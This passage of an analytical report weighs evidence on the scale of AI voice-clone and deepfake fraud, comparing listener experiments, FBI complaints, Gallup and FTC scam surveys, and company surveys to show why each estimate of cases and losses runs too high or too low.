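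In a second study, the clones were even harder to recognise. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played 50 British listeners 40 real voices and 40 clones, each made from about four minutes of recordings. The listeners judged 62 percent of the real voices and 58 percent of the clones to be human, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the clips, which may have taken away some clues.

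Lavan and colleagues also found that suspicion depends on the other voices people hear. Listeners took 38 percent of 40 real recordings for AI when they were mixed with clones, but only 19 percent when the same recordings were mixed with more obviously artificial voices. Outside the laboratory, people may similarly become quicker to suspect a clone as they hear more about convincing ones, and complaints that mention AI could rise without any change in what criminals do.

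The false alarms matter because most fraudulent calls may not use a clone. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 fraudulent calls use one. At the error rates Barrington and colleagues found, victims would recognise about 30 of the 50 clones but also suspect AI in about 310 of the 950 other calls. They would report 340 AI calls instead of 50, and only 9 percent of those reports would be right.

Real victims mention AI much less often than this. Only about 1 percent of people who complained to the FBI about government impersonation mentioned it. The laboratory listeners had to give an answer for every clip, while someone filling in a complaint form may never consider whether AI was involved. If 10 of the 1,000 victims in the example mentioned AI, and they were no better than the listeners at telling voices apart, about one of the 10 would be right. The count would then be far too low, even though most of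 the complaints in it were mistaken.

Victims often learn more afterwards than the listeners did. A father who phones his son and finds him safe at home knows that the caller was an impostor. If he is sure that he heard his son's voice, he has some reason to suspect a clone, since listeners in the first experiment accepted a clone as the same speaker about seven times as often as a similar-sounding stranger. But those listeners were calm and had just heard the real voice for comparison, whereas frightened grandparents fell for impostors long before anyone could clone a voice.

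Both experiments used the voices of strangers, and a parent might notice flaws in a clone of their child's voice that a stranger would miss. Voice cloning has also advanced since Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024, so listeners may now miss more. Teaching people what to listen for may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but didn't make the listeners better at identifying them.

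These results apply to only a small part of the FBI's $893 million, because most of that money was lost to investment fraud, where the victim may have seen an advertisement or exchanged messages without hearing a familiar voice. Someone who has chatted with a fake adviser for months has even less evidence of whether AI was involved, since a chatbot's messages can look just like a person's.

Whether a complaint mentions AI also seems to depend partly on the complainant's age. In the FBI's data, AI comes up in 2.7 percent of complaints from people aged 17 or younger and 1.6 percent of those from people over 60. Young people may encounter more crimes that involve AI, such as extortion with fake nude images, or they may be quicker to suspect it. People over 60 filed 14 percent of the AI-related complaints but reported 39 percent of the losses, an average of about $112,000 per complaint. If older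 victims are less likely to recognise AI, the FBI's count could be missing some of the most expensive cases.

### Figures for 2026 and from other police forces

The FBI published its 2025 figures on 6 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. On the same schedule, a full count for 2026 would appear in April 2027, five months after the November report. The FBI did not track AI-related complaints in 2023 or 2024, so there is also no earlier count to project from.

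In July 2026 the FBI warned that criminals had made deepfake videos of a senior FBI leader urging people to report crimes on a fake IC3 website. The site's form asks for a name, contact details, the type of scam and the amount lost, which would help the criminals approach the same victim again. Victims who report only to the fake site won't appear in the FBI's count.

Hong Kong police counted three deepfake frauds from the start of 2023 to the end of May 2024, or about two a year. The United States has about 45 times as many people, so the same rate there would give roughly 100 cases a year, compared with the FBI's 22,364. Deepfakes have become more common since the Hong Kong count, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of more than two hundred times. Much of the difference probably comes from the FBI's far broader definition.

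## Surveys of the public and of companies

Surveys can include victims who never filed a complaint or made the news. One survey implies that roughly 1.8 million US adults lost money in 2025 to scams that seemed to involve AI. In surveys of companies, the share that had faced or suspected a deepfake ranges from a quarter to three quarters. These results suggest far more AI-enabled fraud than the November report's 1,500 incidents. But they depend on what respondents remember and suspect, and none of the surveys measures the money stolen with deepfakes.

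### What Americans lost to scams

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) is based on a survey of 5,173 US adults, who answered online or by mail in January and February 2026. Gallup published the report in June with the Stop Scams Alliance, and the funders include JPMorganChase, AT&T and Meta. The respondents belong to a panel that Gallup recruits mainly by calling random phone numbers, which makes them more representative than people who volunteer for online surveys. The margin of error for the whole sample is ±1.6 percentage points.

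Gallup asked respondents whether, during 2025, a scammer had deceived them or someone else in their household "into losing money or providing access to a financial account". It told them to leave out identity theft and card fraud unless someone had personally tricked the victim. Respondents whose household had suffered several scams described only the most costly one.

Six percent of adults, or about 15 million people, said they had personally lost money to a scam. Another 4 percent said someone else in their household had. Gallup estimated the total loss at about $68 billion by multiplying the share of adults who were victims (5.8 percent) by the adult population (267 million) and the victims' mean loss ($4,371). The estimate includes any money that victims later recovered, because the question asked for the amount originally lost.

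A few large losses make up most of that money. According to Malek Ash's *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (2026), victims lost $500 or less in 56 percent of the scams, but the mean loss, including scams on other household members, was $5,578. Those smaller losses therefore account for at most 5 percent of the money.

The national estimate is very sensitive to individual answers. Each respondent stands for about 52,000 adults, so one person who lost $100,000 adds about $5.2 billion to the estimate, more than three times the November report's total of $1.5 billion. Gallup gives a 95 percent confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion.

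Wording can also change the results. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) reports that 17 percent of US adults said scammers had got them to give away money. In the Gallup survey, 24 percent said a scammer had deceived them into losing money at some time in their adult life. Someone who typed a card number into a fake online shop has lost money but may not think of it as giving money away.

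### Why complaints add up to less

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, collects fraud reports from the public. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) gives totals of 3 million reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025. The survey estimate is more than four times as high. The FTC's database also holds reports from nearly 180 other sources, including the FBI's complaint center, so adding the FTC and FBI totals would count some reports twice.

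Unreported scams could explain nearly all of the difference. In the Gallup survey, victims had reported only 13 percent of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement, but the rate rose from 3 percent for scams under $125 to 20 percent for those that cost $2,000 or more. The larger scams account for nearly nine tenths or more of the money, so victims would have reported roughly 20 percent of the $68 billion, or $13.6 billion. That is close to the FTC's $15.9 billion. The calculation is rough because only 59 respondents described a scam reported to a federal body.

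The survey estimate also leaves out children, second scams in the same year, and anything respondents forgot or preferred not to mention. These omissions lower it. Some respondents may have reported a scam from late 2024 as happening in 2025, which would raise it.

Very large losses are a bigger problem. The FTC attributes much of the growth in its total to people who report losing $100,000 or more. A survey with about 300 personal victims may include none of these people and produce a total that is too low, or include one or two too many and produce a total that is much too high.

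Researchers can also estimate total losses by scaling up the complaints. The FTC has estimated that fraud cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about sixteen times the amount they reported. It also cites a study in which only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025. Both loss estimates exceed the upper bound of the survey's confidence interval.

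Scaling up reported losses to estimate the total is risky because the share of victims who report a scam differs from the share of lost money that is reported. Dividing the FTC's $15.9 billion by 13 percent gives $122 billion, while dividing by 20 percent gives about $80 billion. An estimate that assumes people are equally likely to report large and small losses will therefore be too high.

### Why 12 percent of $68 billion is not the loss to AI

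Respondents to the Gallup survey said that 12 percent of the scams included "AI or a deepfake". If those scams also accounted for 12 percent of the $68 billion in losses, they took about $8.2 billion, more than five times the loss in the November report.

But the 12 percent is a share of the number of scams, not of the money lost. If each of the 1.8 million AI scams had cost the median of $500, the total would be about $0.9 billion. In the FBI's 2025 data, the mean loss in complaints that mention AI was nearly twice the mean for all complaints. If the same ratio held here, the total would be about $16 billion.

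The two numbers also cover different groups. The 12 percent includes scams on other members of the household, while the $68 billion covers only respondents' own losses. Respondents reporting a scam on someone else may know what the caller sounded like only from that person's account.

Gallup could add up the losses of the respondents who said yes, but fewer than 60 of the 472 who described a scam did so. The 12 percent figure has a margin of error of about three points, and a single loss of $100,000 in so small a group would again add about $5 billion to the estimate.

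Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether the scammer had used AI. Only 2.2 percent of complaints to the FBI mention AI, probably in part because the FBI's form has no question about it. A direct question prompts people to report things they would otherwise leave out, but it also leads some to guess. If one in ten victims of an ordinary scam wrongly answered yes, those answers alone would account for nearly 10 of the 12 percentage points. Other victims will have failed to recognize AI when it was used, and the survey can't show which mistake was more common.

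The phrase "AI or a deepfake" also covers much more than audio and video. Forty percent of the scams involved a website that collected financial or personal information, and only 15 percent began with a phone call. A victim who noticed AI-written text on a fake shop's website could reasonably have answered yes.

The survey is still useful evidence about the number of victims. Even if nine in ten yes answers were wrong, about 180,000 US adults would have lost money to a scam involving AI in 2025, more than a hundred times the November report's count.

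### How many companies have faced a deepfake

Pindrop conducted the company survey mentioned in the first section. It surveyed 250 security leaders at US companies with at least 1,000 employees, and 74 percent said they had encountered or suspected a deepfake attack in the past year. IT Business Net's *Deepfakes Are Hitting the Enterprise, but 90% Lack Purpose-Built Defenses* (2026) reproduces Pindrop's press release of 28 September 2026.

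Pindrop sells deepfake detection for voice and video calls, and it stresses in its release that only 10 percent of respondents had tools built for this purpose. The release doesn't explain how Pindrop recruited the respondents. If people who already worried about deepfakes were more likely to take part, the 74 percent is too high.

The research company Gartner asked a narrower question and got a lower figure. *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner surveyed 297 senior cybersecurity leaders from March to May 2026. In the previous 12 months, 41 percent had had at least one incident involving a deepfake on an employee's audio call, and 36 percent had had one on a video call. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports that a larger share, 79 percent, had seen ordinary email phishing or a similar email fraud.

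A year earlier, Gartner (2025) asked a broader question and found that 62 percent of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack. The lowest figure comes from Tandem's *2026 Deepfakes Report* (2026), which covers financial institutions.

| Survey | Respondents | What they had experienced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pindrop, 2026 | 250 security leaders at large US companies | A deepfake attack, encountered or suspected | 74% |
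| Gartner, 2025 | 302 cybersecurity leaders in several world regions | A deepfake attack that deceived people or exploited automated processes | 62% |
| Gartner, 2026 | 297 senior cybersecurity leaders | A deepfake on an employee's audio call | 41% |
| Gartner, 2026 | The same 297 | A deepfake on an employee's video call | 36% |
| Tandem, 2026 | Financial institutions | A suspected or confirmed deepfake, cloned voice or AI impersonation attempt | 25% |

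Pindrop's 74 percent and Gartner's 41 percent may not conflict. Some organisations had deepfakes on both audio and video calls, and others on only one. The share that had at least one of the two is between 41 percent, if every organisation with a fake video call also had a fake audio call, and 77 percent, if none had both. Pindrop's figure is near the top of that range.

Pindrop's wording also covers more cases. A security leader can "suspect" an attack after one odd phone call, and a deepfake attack could be a fake job applicant or a public video of the chief executive rather than a fake call to an employee.

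Gartner's 2025 question included attacks on automated processes, which could cover automated identity checks, while its 2026 figures cover only calls to employees and separate audio from video. The drop from 62 to 41 percent between the surveys therefore doesn't mean that attacks became less common.

But wording can't explain the whole difference, because Tandem used a broad question and still only 25 percent answered yes. Its respondents may have been smaller organisations that attract fewer attacks. Another 21 percent answered "don't know", which is understandable for a company that doesn't record its calls. If Pindrop's respondents had no such option, some may have answered yes because they couldn't rule out an attack.

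None of these percentages can be converted into a number of incidents, because a company that received one fake call counts the same as one that received fifty. Most of the calls may also have failed. Kobie describes the cases in Gartner's survey as attempts, while Gibson calls them incidents.

### From total cost to money stolen

Among the organisations in Pindrop's survey that had experienced or suspected an attack, nearly half put its cost at $500,000 or more, and one in four reported at least $1 million from a single incident. These amounts include repairs and staff time as well as direct losses. Palmer later explains this, but he calls the amounts "losses" in one sentence, which could be misread on its own as meaning money stolen.

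A company can face high costs without losing money to the fraudster, for example if it stops the payment but then hires investigators. Nearly half of the affected organisations also reported later cyberattacks such as ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one* (Pogorelec, 2026) also lists data breaches and lost revenue as consequences. Respondents may have included the cost of a later ransomware attack, which could be far larger than their losses from the deepfake.

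The ratio of total cost to direct loss varies widely. One estimate puts the total cost to US financial firms at $5.47 for every dollar of fraud, though it is unclear who first published it or how they calculated it. At that ratio, an incident with a total cost of $1 million involves a direct loss of about $183,000. The engineering firm Arup had a total cost of £25.4 million, including about £20 million in stolen money, which is a ratio of roughly 1.27. At that ratio, the same $1 million incident would involve a direct loss of about $790,000.

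The ratio is probably higher for small thefts, because some investigative work is the same whatever the amount stolen. An average for all fraud against financial firms is therefore a poor guide to the ratio for a transfer the size of Arup's.

Applying the $5.47 ratio to the November report's $1.5 billion would give a total cost of $8.2 billion. Taking 12 percent of $68 billion happens to give the same figure, but the two results don't support each other, because the first would be the total cost of incidents in 2026 and the second is a poor estimate of what US adults lost directly in 2025.

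### What surveys and databases each miss

The November figures appear to come from an incident database, not a survey. Ahmed (2026), the chief executive of Resemble AI, writes in *The growing problem of knowing what's real*, published on 26 November, that the company's own database had tracked more than 1,500 verified incidents in 2026 and $1.5 billion in direct losses. The incidents include fabricated news footage, so they are not all frauds. The website that carried his article summarises it in one sentence, which links all 1,500 to fraud in nearly the same words as the November claim.

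Ahmed also cites Gartner's 2026 survey, which shows how much a database can leave out. Forty-one percent of the 297 respondents, or about 122 organisations, reported at least one deepfake audio call. By early November, Resemble AI's database had only about 100 corporate frauds worldwide for 2026. The periods differ, but the gap is still very large because Gartner's respondents are a tiny fraction of the world's companies. Many of the incidents they reported were probably failed attempts, which rarely make the news, and some may not have involved a deepfake at all.

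Small thefts from individuals are even less likely to get into a database. Victims reported 79 percent of the scams in the Gallup survey to someone, but usually to a bank or a payment app, so most of these thefts probably never make the news.

Databases are better than surveys at recording rare, very large frauds. The European investment network described earlier took about €700 million, probably from about 5,700 people. If a fraud of that size had happened entirely in the United States, a sample of 5,173 adults would have only about a one in nine chance of including any of its victims. If it did include one, that person's loss of about $143,000 would add more than $7 billion to the national estimate, roughly nine times what the fraud took.

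A compiler can also check database entries later against police findings, as in the Arup case. Survey respondents are anonymous, which may make them more willing to admit being fooled, but nobody can check later whether the voice they heard was a clone.
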